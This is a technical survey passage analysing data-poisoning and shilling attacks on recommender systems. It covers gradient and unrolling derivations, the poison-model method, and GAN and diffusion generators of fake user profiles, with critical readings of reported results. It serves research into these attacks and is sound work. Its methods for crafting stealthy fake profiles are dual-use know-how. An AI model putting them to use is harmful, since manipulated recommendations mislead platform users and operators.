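$$L_{\text{adv}}=-\sum_{u\in U}\log\frac{\exp(r_{ut})}{\sum_i\exp(r_{ui})}$$

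The fraction converts a user's scores into shares that add up to 1 over the catalogue. The loss falls when the target's share rises, either because the target's score goes up or because other scores go down.

This substitute follows the hit ratio only loosely. Its slope with respect to $r_{ut}$ is $-(1-s_u)$, where $s_u$ is the target's share for user $u$. WRMF fits its scores to zeros and ones, so most scores lie between 0 and 1. In a catalogue of 10,000 items, a target that scores 1 when all other items score 0 has a share of only 0.0003, so the slope is close to −1 for practically every user. A user for whom the target ranks 11th therefore counts no more than one for whom it ranks 8,000th, although a small score increase would get the target into the first user's recommended list and no realistic increase would get it into the second's.

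Clicks are also either 0 or 1, and gradient descent needs values that can change by small amounts. Tang and colleagues therefore let the fake users' entries take fractional values during the optimisation and convert them back to clicks.

### Two routes from a fake click to a recommendation

A fake click can affect the attacker's loss in two ways, and the gradient has a term for each:

$$\frac{dL_{\text{adv}}}{d\hat X}=\frac{\partial L_{\text{adv}}}{\partial\hat X}+\frac{\partial L_{\text{adv}}}{\partial\theta^*}\,\frac{d\theta^*}{d\hat X}$$

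The first term is how much the loss would change if the click changed but the trained parameters did not. The second is the change caused by retraining. In matrix factorisation the first term is zero, because fake clicks can't alter a real user's scores while the vectors stay fixed, so the poisoning affects the loss only through retraining.

The one-factor model from the first section has few enough numbers to show this. Write $a$, $b$ and $c$ for the fake user's entries for items A, B and T. One pass of training gives the fake user the factor $f$ and then gives the target the factor $q_T$:

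$$f=\frac{a-b}{3},\qquad q_T=\frac{c\,f}{4+f^2}$$

Real users have a factor of 1, so $q_T$ is also their score for T. Hold both factors fixed, and changing $a$ does nothing to the score. Let them respond, and at the profile that clicks T and A the derivative is

$$\frac{dq_T}{da}=\frac13\cdot\frac{4-f^2}{(4+f^2)^2}\approx0.077$$

The derivative is −0.077 for B and 0.081 for the click on T. The attacker can see from these three numbers that the clicks on T and A help and that a click on B would hurt, without trying the other profiles. If the real users' scores for A and B stay at 1 and −1, the target's share is 0.26 for each user. The slope of the promotion loss with respect to the click on A is then −3 × 0.74 × 0.077, or about −0.17.

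An attacker hardly needs calculus to choose between two possible fillers, but with thousands, the same calculation ranks all of them at once, and the attacker needs the second term.

### What the earlier attacks left out

Tang and colleagues claim that most earlier work treated the trained parameters as constants when computing the gradient, and so dropped the second term. This cannot be literally true of attacks on matrix factorisation, because the direct term is zero there and an attack that used only that term would never have changed its fake users.

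In fact Li, Wang and colleagues (2016), in *Data Poisoning Attacks on Factorization-Based Collaborative Filtering*, wrote out the chain rule through the trained vectors four years earlier. Their attacker knows the victim's data, algorithm and settings. Each fake user rates a random set of items, and the attack adjusts only the rating values. To find how the trained vectors respond, Li and colleagues used the conditions that hold at the minimum of the training loss, where every user's vector is a regression on the item vectors and every item's vector is a regression on the user vectors. They differentiated each regression while holding the other vectors fixed. If fake user $v$ changes the rating of item $j$, this gives

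$$\frac{\partial p_v}{\partial x_{vj}}=\Big(\lambda I+\sum_i q_iq_i^\top\Big)^{-1}q_j,\qquad\frac{\partial q_j}{\partial x_{vj}}=\Big(\lambda I+\sum_u p_up_u^\top\Big)^{-1}p_v$$

where the first sum covers the items that $v$ rated and the second covers the users who rated $j$. They set the derivative of every real user's vector to zero.

Under these formulas, changing the rating of A in the one-factor model moves the fake user's factor and A's own factor, but not T's, because T's regression treats the fake user as fixed. The derivative of a real user's score for T with respect to the rating of A is therefore zero again. The 0.077 appears only when the derivative also includes the effect of A's rating on T through the fake user. So Li and colleagues did differentiate through training, but their gradient misses a filler's effect when the goal is simply to raise one item's scores. Tang and colleagues'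 charge overstates the problem with the method but is about right on the consequence. This omission matters less for Li and colleagues' other goal, disturbing all the predictions at once, because a change in A's own vector counts as success there.

Fang, Gong and Liu (2020), in *Influence Function based Data Poisoning Attacks to Top-N Recommender Systems*, also took account of retraining, in a different place. An influence function estimates how a model's predictions would change if it were retrained without one of its data points. It does so from the first and second derivatives of the training loss, with no actual retraining. Fang and colleagues used it to find the real users whose ratings most affect the predictions for the target, and measured the attacker's loss on those users only. They then set the ratings of one fake user at a time by gradient descent. On data from the review site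 Yelp, fake users amounting to 0.5% of the real ones put a randomly chosen item on 150 times as many lists. (They present the selection of influential users as a hard combinatorial problem and solve it with an approximate greedy algorithm. But they define a group's influence as the sum of its members' influences, so sorting the users and taking the top ones solves it exactly.)

### Unrolling the training run

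Tang and colleagues compute the second term by unrolling, which means treating the entire training run as one long formula. Suppose training consists of $L$ steps of gradient descent with step size $\alpha$:

$$\theta_l=\theta_{l-1}-\alpha\,\nabla_\theta L_{\text{train}}(\theta_{l-1},\hat X)$$

The fake clicks appear in every step. Differentiating one step shows how their effect builds up:

$$\frac{d\theta_l}{d\hat X}=(I-\alpha H_{l-1})\,\frac{d\theta_{l-1}}{d\hat X}-\alpha\,\frac{\partial^2L_{\text{train}}}{\partial\theta\,\partial\hat X}$$

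Here $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss. The last term is the effect the fake clicks add at this step, and the first carries forward the effect of all earlier steps.

The attacker does not need to build these matrices, which would be enormous. Software for training neural networks can compute the gradient for every fake cell by working backwards from $L_{\text{adv}}$, step by step. This takes a few times as long as one training run.

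Backpropagating through the surrogate's training takes a lot of memory because the backward pass needs the parameters as they stood at every step. With $m$ parameters and $L$ training steps, the attacker must store on the order of $Lm$ numbers, where ordinary training needs only about $m$. A surrogate with 20,000 users and items in total and 64 factors for each has 1.28 million parameters, so a hundred steps take up about half a gigabyte, which fits easily on a graphics card. With a million users and items, the same hundred steps need about 26 gigabytes, and a thousand steps need more memory than any single graphics card has.

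Truncated unrolling saves memory by backpropagating through only the last few training steps and treating earlier parameters as constants. How much of the derivative it misses depends on how fast the effects of earlier steps fade. In a direction where $\alpha H$ is 0.1, each further step shrinks an earlier effect by a tenth, so the last five steps of a long run supply 41% of the derivative and the last twenty supply 88%. Where the training loss is flatter and $\alpha H$ is 0.01, the last twenty supply only 18%.

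Cutting the chain very short can remove the useful part. The pass in the one-factor model has two steps, the fake user's regression and then the target's. Going back through only the second step gives the correct derivative for the click on T but zero for A and B, the same gap as in the 2016 formulas.

When Tang and colleagues compared the two versions on synthetic data, full unrolling gave the stronger attack. This supports their main claim that inexact gradients had made earlier attacks weaker than they could have been.

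However, full unrolling was not always the best choice. One possible reason is that the gradient is exact only for one surrogate, one run of $L$ steps and one set of fractional clicks. The attacker later converts the fractions to zeros and ones, and the best fractional profile may not produce the best binary one. The problem also has many local optima, and a more accurate gradient may only lead more reliably to the nearest one.

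### A surrogate that reads the fake clicks

The attacker can also avoid some of the unrolling by picking a surrogate whose direct part is not zero, such as the item autoencoder that Tang and colleagues used. It takes in an item's column, the list of everyone who clicked that item, whereas the autoencoders in the first section take in a user's row. It compresses the column, then expands it into a predicted score for each user. The column includes the fake users, so a fake click changes the network's input, and therefore the real users' scores, even when the weights are frozen.

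That gives the attacker a gradient with little or no unrolling, but it is a different gradient. With the weights frozen, a fake click on a filler changes only that filler's column, and so only that filler's scores. The filler is one of the target's rivals in the promotion loss, so the direct part of the gradient measures only whether the click would strengthen or weaken a rival. It leaves out the chance that, after training on a fake user who clicked both A and T, the model will score T higher for users who like A. The network learns that association by changing its weights, so the attacker has to differentiate through at least some of the training to capture the effect.

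### A model trained to look already attacked

Huang, Mu and colleagues (2021), in *Data Poisoning Attacks to Deep Learning Based Recommender Systems*, formulated the same kind of two-level problem for NeuMF but chose not to solve it, because NeuMF takes users and items as identity numbers, and gradients can't pass through those to the input. The attacker could treat the fake ratings as the variables instead, but would have to retrain a neural network after every small change, perhaps thousands of times for each fake user. They also thought the effect of small gradient steps would be too easily lost in the randomness of training a network on sparse data.

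In their alternative, the attacker first builds a model that behaves as the victim would after a successful attack. The attacker then finds the items that this model predicts a fake user would like, and has the fake user click them.

To say what success means, Huang and colleagues needed their own substitute for the hit ratio. For a real user $u$ with top-K list $L_u$ and predicted scores $\hat y$, the loss is

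$$l_u=\max\Big\{\min_{i\in L_u}\log\hat y_{ui}-\log\hat y_{ut},\;-\kappa\Big\}$$

This loss compares the target with the lowest-scoring item on the list. If the tenth and last item scores 0.30, a target scoring 0.03 gives a loss of log 10, or 2.3, and a target scoring 0.30 gives a loss of zero. With $\kappa=1$, the setting in the experiments, the loss keeps falling until the target scores about 2.7 times as much as the last item. Beyond that, the target is treated as safely on the user's list, and that user no longer influences the optimisation. Tang and colleagues' loss has no such threshold. But the logarithm in this loss gives heavy weight to users who are far from accepting the target, so the attack also puts effort into users it is unlikely to win.

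Huang and colleagues call their surrogate the poison model. It has the same structure and settings as the victim. During the attack they train it on

$$L_{\text{train}}+\lambda\Big(\|\hat y_v\|^2+\eta\sum_u l_u\Big)$$

where $\hat y_v$ is the vector of scores that the model predicts for the fake user $v$, and the sum covers the real users who have not rated the target. The first term keeps the model accurate on real data. Without it the model could put the target at the top of everyone's list and resemble no recommender that an operator would ever deploy. With their settings, $\lambda=0.01$ and $\eta=100$, the promotion term has a weight of 1 and the penalty on the fake user's scores a weight of 0.01.

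The gradient here adjusts the model's parameters and never the fake profile, so it is the ordinary kind that any training software computes. The attack builds one fake user at a time:

1. Add a fake user whose only click is on the target.
2. Train the poison model in the normal way on the real users and all the fake ones so far.
3. Continue training with the promotion term added.
4. Read off the model's predicted scores for the new fake user, multiply each by that item's selection probability, and take the $n$ highest items other than the target as fillers.
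5. Multiply the selection probabilities of those fillers by a constant $\delta$ below 1, add the finished profile to the data, and return to step 1.

In the one-factor model, this leads to the right filler. Real users have a factor of 1, so promoting T to them means making T's factor positive. If step 3 raises it to 0.5, the regression gives a fake user who has clicked only T a factor of 0.5/3.25, or about 0.15. The predicted score is then 0.15 for A and −0.15 for B, so the attacker picks A.

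In a model trained on a user's actual clicks, items with high predicted scores tend to be ones the user clicked. Step 4 relies on this to infer the fake users' clicks from their predicted scores, but here the attacker has forced the model into a state that the data did not produce. The resulting profiles fit that state, but the procedure doesn't check whether adding them to the training data would produce it. An unrolled gradient does measure the effect of adding profiles, at least on the surrogate. Whether the shortcut works therefore has to be tested by experiment.

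Without the selection probabilities, the poison model might recommend nearly the same fillers to every fake user, which would repeat any prediction error in all the profiles. All the probabilities start at 1. With $\delta=0.9$, an item with a predicted score of 0.8 has an adjusted score of 0.58 after three selections, so an unused item with a score of 0.6 overtakes it. Once every item has been a filler at least once, the probabilities return to 1. In Huang and colleagues' tests on MovieLens 100K, the best $\delta$ was around 0.9, and leaving out the decay weakened the attack.

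### White-box results on NeuMF

In the main experiments the attacker knew the victim's training data, structure and settings. Huang and colleagues converted all ratings to clicks, gave each fake user 30 fillers, and attacked NeuMF on three datasets. They chose random targets from the whole catalogue and unpopular targets from items with fewer than 6 ratings on MovieLens 100K, 10 on MovieLens 1M and 12 on Last.fm, a dataset of listeners and musical artists. They averaged the results over ten targets of each kind (five on MovieLens 1M) and, because NeuMF's results vary between runs, over 30 trainings of the victim. The table gives the HR@10 when the number of fake users is 5% of the number of real ones.

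| Attack | MovieLens 100K, random | MovieLens 100K, unpopular | Last.fm, random | Last.fm, unpopular | MovieLens 1M, random | MovieLens 1M, unpopular |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0025 | 0 | 0.0024 | 0.0003 | 0.0017 | 0 |
| Random fillers | 0.0078 | 0.0025 | 0.0216 | 0.0118 | 0.0069 | 0.0024 |
| Bandwagon | 0.0081 | 0.0024 | 0.0176 | 0.0094 | 0.0080 | 0.0034 |
| Matrix-factorisation attack | 0.0090 | 0.0033 | 0.0210 | 0.0118 | 0.0060 | 0.0029 |
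| Poison model | 0.0151 | 0.0206 | 0.0243 | 0.0161 | 0.0099 | 0.0060 |

The poison model did best in every column. Its advantage is clear on MovieLens 100K, where it raised the hit ratio of random targets from 0.0025 to 0.0151, compared with 0.0090 for the best baseline. It raised the hit ratio of unpopular targets from 0 to 0.0206, about six times the best baseline's result.

These effects are small in numbers of people. On MovieLens 100K, 5% is 47 fake accounts, which is more than the number of extra people they reached: about 12 for a random target and about 19 for an unpopular one. Each list has ten places for 1,682 films to share, so an average film's HR@10 is 10/1,682, or 0.006. The attack therefore took a typical film from well below average exposure to two and a half times the average. A seller might value that increase, but the film still appeared on few users' lists.

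The advantage over random fillers almost disappears for random targets on Last.fm, at 0.0243 against 0.0216. This may be because Huang and colleagues set $\delta$ to 0.3 there, which is a very fast decay. When they examined the fillers for one target, no artist appeared more than twice. The 35 fake users made about 1,050 filler clicks, so the fillers must have covered at least 525 of the 1,594 artists, which is not very different from choosing them at random.

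The matrix-factorisation baseline is the 2016 attack of Li and colleagues, and it may have been at an unfair disadvantage. It picks each fake user's items at random and optimises only the ratings. In these experiments, NeuMF was trained only on whether a user had rated an item, so if Huang and colleagues kept the random choice of items, the optimised ratings were lost before training. The results fit this explanation, since the baseline is within 0.0015 of the random attack in every column, sometimes above it and sometimes below. Huang and colleagues instead attribute the baseline's weakness to NeuMF's extra nonlinear layers.

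That leaves no strong learned attack to compare with the poison model. Huang and colleagues left out Fang and colleagues' attack because it would have required deriving an influence function for NeuMF, and they did not run Tang and colleagues' unrolled attack. The table shows that choosing fillers with a model usually beats choosing them by a simple rule, but not whether the shortcut gives up anything compared with an accurate gradient.

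Huang and colleagues also tried to separate the effect of the fillers from that of the click on the target. They stopped forcing fake users to click the target and let each attack choose all 31 items by its own rule. On MovieLens 100K, the three baselines fell back to between 0.0024 and 0.0025, the level without any attack, while the poison model still reached 0.0064. This doesn't show that its fillers promote the target unaided, because the poison model's training raises the target's predicted scores, so the target could easily be among the 31 items it selects.

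### Later changes to the gradient and the objective

Retraining the surrogate after every update still takes up the largest share of the computation in attacks like Tang and colleagues'. *Accelerating the Surrogate Retraining for Poisoning Attacks against Recommender Systems* (Yunfan Wu, Qi Cao and colleagues, RecSys 2024) is about speeding up this step. Attackers can also reduce the computation by retraining less often. *Shilling Recommender Systems by Generating Side-feature-aware Fake User Profiles* (2025) uses a neural network to generate both the fake ratings and the fake users' personal details. Its ideal procedure is to retrain the surrogate after each batch of profiles and differentiate through a single unrolled step, but freezing the surrogate over several batches gave comparable results with much less computation. This is possible because the surrogate, like the item autoencoder,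 takes the fake profiles as input. Freezing a matrix factorisation surrogate would make the gradient zero.

Xie, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpness-Aware Poisoning*, shift the surrogate's trained parameters slightly in the direction that most harms the attack, then compute the gradient there, so that the profiles depend less on one exact model. Zhu, Jiang and Chai combine an influence function with the fast gradient sign method, which moves every entry by the same amount and uses only the sign of its gradient. This is fast but discards information about which entries matter most.

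Other researchers have changed what the attacker tries to minimise. In 2022, Li, Di and Chen, in *Revisiting Injective Attacks on Recommender Systems*, objected that existing attacks concentrate on difficult users, who have little inclination towards the target, and so waste much of a limited budget. The objection applies to the promotion loss above, in which the user at 8,000th place counts as much as the one at 11th. Their objective gives more weight to users who are easy to win, and spreads these over different communities so that the largest ones don't dominate. (The title is easy to confuse with that of Tang and colleagues' paper, and with *Revisiting Data Poisoning Attacks on Deep Learning Based Recommender Systems*, by Wang, Liu and colleagues (2023).)

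In *IndirectAD* (2025), the fake users promote a second item, the trigger, and tie the target to it, so that the target gains as the trigger spreads. The attacker can choose a trigger that is easier to promote than the target. The one-factor model suggests why this could help. A target whose factor starts at zero has no effect on where the model places the fake user, and has to get its position from an item that real users already like.

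None of these objectives includes a cost for looking fake. *Retrieval-Augmented Review Generation for Poisoning Recommender Systems* (2025), an attack that writes reviews as well as ratings, puts that cost into the outer problem:

$$\min_{\hat X}\;\lambda L_{\text{attack}}+(1-\lambda)L_{\text{conspicuous}}$$

The inner problem then involves training two models. The attacker uses one to measure the effect of the profiles and the other to measure how conspicuous the profiles are, and $\lambda$ sets how much effect to give up to make them less conspicuous.

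## Generating realistic fake profiles with an attack goal built in

The gradient-based attacks find clicks that move the target, but most have no term that keeps a fake profile similar to a real person's. Christakopoulou and Banerjee started from realistic profiles, but their second stage changed the ratings without using the GAN again. From 2020, several groups tried to train a single generator to make profiles that were both realistic and effective in the attack. Their methods differ most in how they include the attack goal in training, and some barely include it.

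### AUSH: a real profile with a few ratings added

AUSH ("augmented shilling"), a 2020 attack by Lin and colleagues, builds each fake user from a real one, the template. Besides the target and the fillers, every fake profile contains the same few "selected items", which the attacker chooses by hand. They might be a competitor's products or the most-rated films in the target's genre.

1. Pick a real user with enough ratings and copy a random sample of them. These are the fillers.
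2. Feed the copied ratings to the generator, a network with five hidden layers, which outputs a rating for each selected item.
3. Give the target the highest rating.

On MovieLens 100K, a finished profile has 94 ratings, of which 90 are copied, three come from the network and one is for the target. By the total variation distance that Christakopoulou and Banerjee used, these profiles are 0.012 from real users, compared with 0.055 for the average attack. A small distance is expected when so many of the ratings are copied.

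The training objective adds up three losses:

$$\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\log D(x)+\mathbb{E}\log(1-D(\hat x))}_{\text{adversarial}}+\underbrace{\sum_{j\in R}(\hat x_j-x_j)^2}_{\text{reconstruction}}+\underbrace{\sum_{j\in S}(5-\hat x_j)^2}_{\text{shilling}}$$

Here $x$ is a real profile, $\hat x$ is a fake one and $S$ is the set of selected items. $R$ contains the selected items that the template user rated, plus a random sample of the selected items they didn't rate, whose missing ratings count as zero. The generator minimises the sum, while the discriminator $D$ maximises the adversarial part.

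The reconstruction loss favors keeping the template user's rating, while the shilling loss favors five stars. If the template user gave a selected film $r$ stars and the generator outputs $\hat x$, the sum $(\hat x-r)^2+(5-\hat x)^2$ is smallest at $\hat x=(r+5)/2$. A three-star rating becomes four stars, and a one-star rating becomes three. The generator therefore gives each fake user higher ratings than the template, but only for the selected items.

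The target item appears in none of these losses. The shilling loss makes fake users resemble people who already like the selected items, so that the recommender will offer those people the target. The hand-designed segmented attack uses the same idea, but it gives filler items the lowest possible rating instead of real ratings. The generator is trained without a recommender, so it gets no signal about whether its profiles promote the target.

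The discriminator is also very simple. Lin and colleagues describe it as having one layer, which makes it a logistic regression on the ratings. It can learn that fake users rate a certain film too highly on average, but not that people who love one film rarely love another. Only the reconstruction loss ties the generated ratings to the rest of the profile.

### What AUSH gained, and from which loss

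The table gives the target item's HR@10 on MovieLens 100K with 50 fake users, averaged over five targets of each kind. The long-tail targets had at most one genuine rating. The attacked models are two factorisation models, one of which uses a neural network (NNMF), and two autoencoders, one of which takes users' rows as input and the other items' columns. The hand-designed column gives the best result among the random, average, segmented and bandwagon attacks.

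| Victim | Random targets: DCGAN | Best hand-designed | AUSH | Long-tail targets: DCGAN | Best hand-designed | AUSH |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NMF | 0.0000 | 0.1787 | 0.1849 | 0.0000 | 0.5276 | 0.5057 |
| NNMF | 0.0013 | 0.1112 | 0.1704 | 0.0000 | 0.2255 | 0.3420 |
| User autoencoder | 0.0000 | 0.0231 | 0.2006 | 0.0000 | 0.5423 | 0.4894 |
| Item autoencoder | 0.0000 | 0.1025 | 0.0990 | 0.0000 | 0.1104 | 0.2369 |

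AUSH beat DCGAN in every comparison, but the DCGAN baseline left out the second stage of the 2019 attack and may have had a fault, so the margin is weak evidence for AUSH. The hand-designed attacks are a better baseline, and AUSH beat the best of them in five of the eight comparisons. Its lead was wide for random targets on the user autoencoder, where it reached about 167 more of the 943 users than the best hand-designed attack.

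AUSH did much worse on Automotive, a sparse set of Amazon reviews where each AUSH profile has only six ratings. The shilling loss is meant to reach users who liked the selected item. Among these users, the segmented attack on the user autoencoder put random target items on 78% of recommendation lists, while AUSH put them on 1.7%.

Lin and colleagues also trained AUSH with some of its losses removed and tested it on the item autoencoder, averaging the results over both kinds of target. The adversarial loss alone gave an HR@10 of 0.088, below the average attack's 0.107. Reconstruction loss alone gave 0.144, and adding the shilling loss raised that to 0.185. With all three losses, HR@10 was 0.168. They cite the increase from 0.144 to 0.168 as evidence for their GAN design, but the shilling loss accounts for the whole increase, and adding the adversarial loss made the promotion slightly weaker.

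Sampling filler items in proportion to their average ratings, instead of at random, had a larger effect and required no training. It raised HR@10 from 0.168 to 0.224.

### Leg-UP: whole stars and a surrogate

In 2022, Lin and colleagues built the attack goal into the training objective. Their attack, Leg-UP ("learning to generate fake user profiles"), again starts from a random sample of a real user's ratings, but its generator, an autoencoder, now rewrites all of them. For each filler item $i$ of fake user $v$, the generator outputs a preference $p_{vi}$ between 0 and 1, which it must then convert to a star rating.

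AUSH did this by rounding after training, with cuts at 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. The rounding could undo part of what the optimisation had achieved, and it treated all users alike. Leg-UP gives every fake user their own cuts $T_{v1}<\dots<T_{v4}$ and learns them along with the network's weights:

$$\hat x_{vi}=1+\sum_{k=1}^{4}H(p_{vi}-T_{vk})$$

where $H$ is 1 for positive numbers and 0 otherwise. A preference of 0.85 gives five stars under the fixed cuts, but a picky fake user whose last cut is at 0.9 gives four.

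The slope of $H$ is zero everywhere except at the jump, where it is undefined, so no gradient can pass through it. To compute gradients, Lin and colleagues replace the step with three joined straight lines. For a cut at 0.5, the replacement rises from 0 to 0.1 as the preference goes from 0 to 0.25, then to 0.9 at 0.75, and to 1 when the preference reaches 1. The slopes are 0.4, 1.6 and 0.4, so the gradient is small but not zero when the preference is far from the cut.

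For the attack goal they took over Tang and colleagues' promotion loss, which they measure on a WRMF surrogate trained on the real and fake ratings together. To save memory, they backpropagate through only the last step of the surrogate's training. The full problem is

$$\min_G\max_D\;\mathbb{E}\log D(x)+\mathbb{E}\log(1-D(\hat x))+L_{\text{adv}}$$

where $L_{\text{adv}}$ is the promotion loss, computed from the retrained surrogate's scores. Training alternates between improving the discriminator, updating the generator against it, and retraining the surrogate and updating the generator on the promotion loss. This joins the two stages of the 2019 attack. The promotion loss now adjusts the weights of the network that produces the profiles, instead of the finished profiles.

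Leg-UP still leaves the choice of filler films to chance and decides only how many stars a fake user gives them. This is a real restriction in the one-factor model. If the template user rated both A and B, five stars for A and one for B give the fake user a factor of (5 − 1)/3, or 1.33, on the side of the real users, while five stars for both would give zero. If the template user rated only B, no rating helps, because WRMF treats an unrated item as 0 and even one star pulls the fake user towards B.

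### Which parts of Leg-UP matter

Lin and colleagues found that Leg-UP was the strongest attack in 30 of 42 combinations of victim model and dataset. They then changed one part of Leg-UP at a time and tested the results on six victims and three datasets. The table shows on how many of the six victims the full version had the higher HR@10.

| Part of Leg-UP | Alternative | MovieLens 100K | FilmTrust | Automotive |
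|---|---|---|---|---|
| Promotion loss on a surrogate | AUSH | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Autoencoder as generator | One adjustable preference per item | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Learned cuts | Fixed rounding | 6 | 3 | 6 |
| Discriminator | None | 0 | 3 | 6 |

The learned cuts helped most consistently, and sometimes by a large margin. On MovieLens 100K, replacing fixed rounding with learned cuts raised HR@10 from 0.008 to 0.246 when the victim was NMF, and from 0.016 to 0.183 when it was NeuMF. Star ratings are coarse, so an optimiser that ignores the rounding can lose most of what it gained.

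The first row is weaker evidence than it looks, because AUSH differs from Leg-UP in its generator and rounding as well as its loss. Also, on MovieLens 100K and FilmTrust, AUSH's scores on the three victim models common to both papers match the 2020 scores to four decimal places, so they were probably carried over rather than measured again alongside Leg-UP.

The discriminator strengthened the attack in 9 of Lin and colleagues' 18 comparisons and weakened it in the other 9, although they conclude that it usually reduces the hit ratio and that its purpose is concealment. On MovieLens 100K, the densest dataset, removing it strengthened the attack on every victim model and raised the hit ratio on NeuMF from 0.183 to 0.563. On Automotive, the sparsest, removing it weakened the attack on every victim, and the hit ratio on the user autoencoder fell from 0.637 to 0.0003. One possible reason, which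 the experiments don't test, is that a surrogate trained on very sparse data predicts other models' behavior poorly, and keeping the fake profiles close to real ones stops them from overfitting to that surrogate.

### GOAT: choosing which items go together

Of the six GAN-based attacks from 2019 to 2022 that Cheng and colleagues list, only Leg-UP and TrialAttack use a surrogate. The others must rely on how they build the profile to influence recommendations. *Ready for Emerging Threats to Recommender Systems?* (Wu, Gao and colleagues, 2021) presents an attack called GOAT that concentrates on choosing the items, which Leg-UP does at random.

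GOAT links two items if at least one user rated both. To create a fake user, it picks a real user as a template. The template also determines how many items the fake user rates, up to 35 on Douban, a Chinese film site, and 18 on Ciao, a British product-review site. GOAT samples items from the template's list but skips those with very few ratings, because they would connect the fake user to almost nobody. If too few items remain, it adds others, preferring those linked to the items already chosen.

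A GAN then generates the ratings. Its generator takes one random number per item and computes a vector for each item and a weight for each pair of items. It then replaces each vector with a weighted sum over the items in the profile, so that the ratings influence one another and extreme values are rare. The discriminator is a Wasserstein critic, which outputs an unbounded score instead of a probability, and a gradient penalty keeps that score from changing too steeply. This design avoids a problem with ordinary discriminators, which give the generator almost no gradient when they can easily detect every fake.

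Wu and colleagues note that a generated rating does not belong to any particular item. The generator receives only noise, so its ratings can't depend on which film is being rated. They add a penalty on the squared difference between the generated ratings and the items' real averages, but because the generator can't tell the items apart, the output with the lowest expected penalty is always the overall average. In one of the two typical patterns they found on Douban, every rating lies between three and four stars. The graph convolution can produce smooth ratings, but it can't reproduce the link between liking one particular film and liking another, so any such links in GOAT's profiles come from the sampling.

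On Douban, with fake users equal to 5% of real ones, GOAT raised the HR@10 of a single target film from zero to 63.6% on a matrix-factorisation victim trained to rank items. The influence-function attack of Fang and colleagues reached 39.5%, AUSH 17.6% and the full two-stage attack of Christakopoulou and Banerjee 2.8%. With ten targets at once, GOAT reached 7.7% and the influence-function attack 7.5%. On Ciao, a mixture of hand-designed attacks beat GOAT on the same kind of victim, with 6.9% against 3.5%.

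The two-stage attack was at a disadvantage here because it produced about 479 ratings per fake user, and Wu and colleagues cut this to 28 to fit the budget, discarding 94% of the ratings it had optimised. They also overstate one result, concluding that every user saw at least one target once the average hit ratio over ten targets passed 10% on Ciao. That ratio means that users saw one target on average, so some may have seen several and others none.

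### Profiles with an age and an occupation

Many recommenders also use personal details such as age, sex and occupation, which a ratings-only fake profile lacks. Yuanrong Wang and Yingpeng Du extended Leg-UP to such systems in *Shilling Recommender Systems by Generating Side-feature-aware Fake User Profiles*. They copied the personal details from real users, because they judged generating them too resource-intensive, and generated ratings to go with them.

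They kept Leg-UP's learned cuts but replaced its autoencoder with a variational one, which encodes a user as a range of possible vectors and draws one at random. The personal details scale and shift the activations in the decoder's last two layers. Wasserstein critics replace the discriminator and score how well the ratings fit the accompanying details. One version limits the critic's slope with a gradient penalty, as in GOAT, and the other does so by rescaling the weights of every layer (spectral normalisation). They mainly wanted more stable training, because the original GAN's profiles tended to be best in the first few rounds and then get worse and worse.

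The main test added 50 fake users, each with at most 36 ratings, to MovieLens 100K. The victim model used personal details, and the surrogate was a differentiable copy of that model. Before the attack, none of the five target items appeared on any top-five list. For the target where the attack worked best, HR@5 reached 0.299 with the original GAN, 0.569 with the gradient penalty and 0.516 with spectral normalisation.

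Wang and Du also tested a version without personal details against NeuMF, for one target. The Wasserstein loss with gradient penalty alone raised HR@5 from 0.086 to 0.216, and the variational generator alone raised it to 0.158. Combining them gave 0.181, so the variational generator strengthened the attack with the original GAN loss but weakened it with the Wasserstein loss. Wang and Du value the generator mainly for concealment.

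The attack's success depended far more on how the victim recommender uses personal details than on either change. In tests on a sample of 604 users from MovieLens 1M, HR@5 for the target with the best results was 0.409 on a NeuMF variant that merges ratings and personal details at the start, but 0.003 on a variant where the details also reach the prediction by a separate route. Even on variants that merge the two at the start, most of the six training rounds checked produced profiles with little or no effect. The attack failed when the personal details were removed and the profiles were used against ratings-only recommenders.

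### Diffusion models

A GAN produces a complete profile in one pass, whereas a diffusion model builds its output by removing noise in many small steps and has no discriminator to keep in balance with a generator. *ToDA* (Liu, Tao and colleagues, 2024) adapts diffusion to generate fake profiles.

Noise suits continuous numbers better than a row of thousands of zeros and ones, so ToDA first trains an autoencoder that compresses each user's clicks to a vector $e_0$ of 64 numbers. Training then mixes in random noise $\epsilon$:

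$$e_s=\sqrt{\bar\alpha_s}\;e_0+\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_s}\;\epsilon$$

The factor $\bar\alpha_s$ shrinks as the step number $s$ grows, until little of the user's encoding is left in the mixture. A network learns to estimate the noise in the mixture by minimizing the loss $\|\epsilon-\epsilon_\theta(e_s,s,e_t)\|^2$. To make a fake user, the attacker encodes a real user, adds noise, uses the network to remove the noise step by step, and decodes the result into clicks.

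ToDA steers profile generation towards the attack only through $e_t$, a vector for the target item, without a surrogate model or an attack loss. It computes $e_t$ by averaging the vectors of the users who clicked the target and spreading them over the click graph, as LightGCN does. At each generation step, $e_t$ enters the network through cross-attention, which compares the partly generated profile with each target and adds information from the targets in proportion to how well they match.

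With a single target, this mechanism adds the same vector to every profile, because the attention weights must sum to 1 and the only target therefore always gets a weight of 1. Whether that vector affects the output depends on the training. If the network is trained on each user paired with an item that the user clicked, it can learn what sort of history goes with which item. If every user is paired with the same target, the vector is constant, and the network can reach the lowest loss without using it.

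The target's vector does seem to steer the generated profiles somewhat. On MovieLens 100K, Liu and colleagues report an HR@10 of 0.097 to 0.116 for the full attack, depending on the victim, and 0.084 without the vector. Without the diffusion, HR@10 was 0.059, lower than for the random attack. The attack used 50 fake users and only a random quarter of the clicks.

ToDA had the highest hit ratio in all nine pairings of victim and dataset. But the main comparison leaves out an unattacked recommender, so it doesn't show how much any attack raised the hit ratio. On FilmTrust, every method scored between 0.18 and 0.20 on every victim. AUSH beat Leg-UP in six of the nine pairings, although only Leg-UP of the two optimises for the target. Leg-UP learns cutoffs for assigning star ratings, but the data are clicks, so it may have lost its main advantage.

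Qiao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Controllable and Stealthy Shilling Attacks via Dispersive Latent Diffusion*, added a second steering signal, the vector of a real user who clicked the target. Their attack, DLDA, works in the vector space of a LightGCN model trained on a quarter of the data. To turn a finished vector $z$ into clicks, it takes the inner product of $z$ with every item's vector and selects the $n$ highest-scoring items, plus the targets. It draws $n$ from a Poisson distribution so that fake users differ in activity. With a mean of 59 clicks, about 95% of draws fall between 44 and 74, so the fake users still vary far less than real users do.

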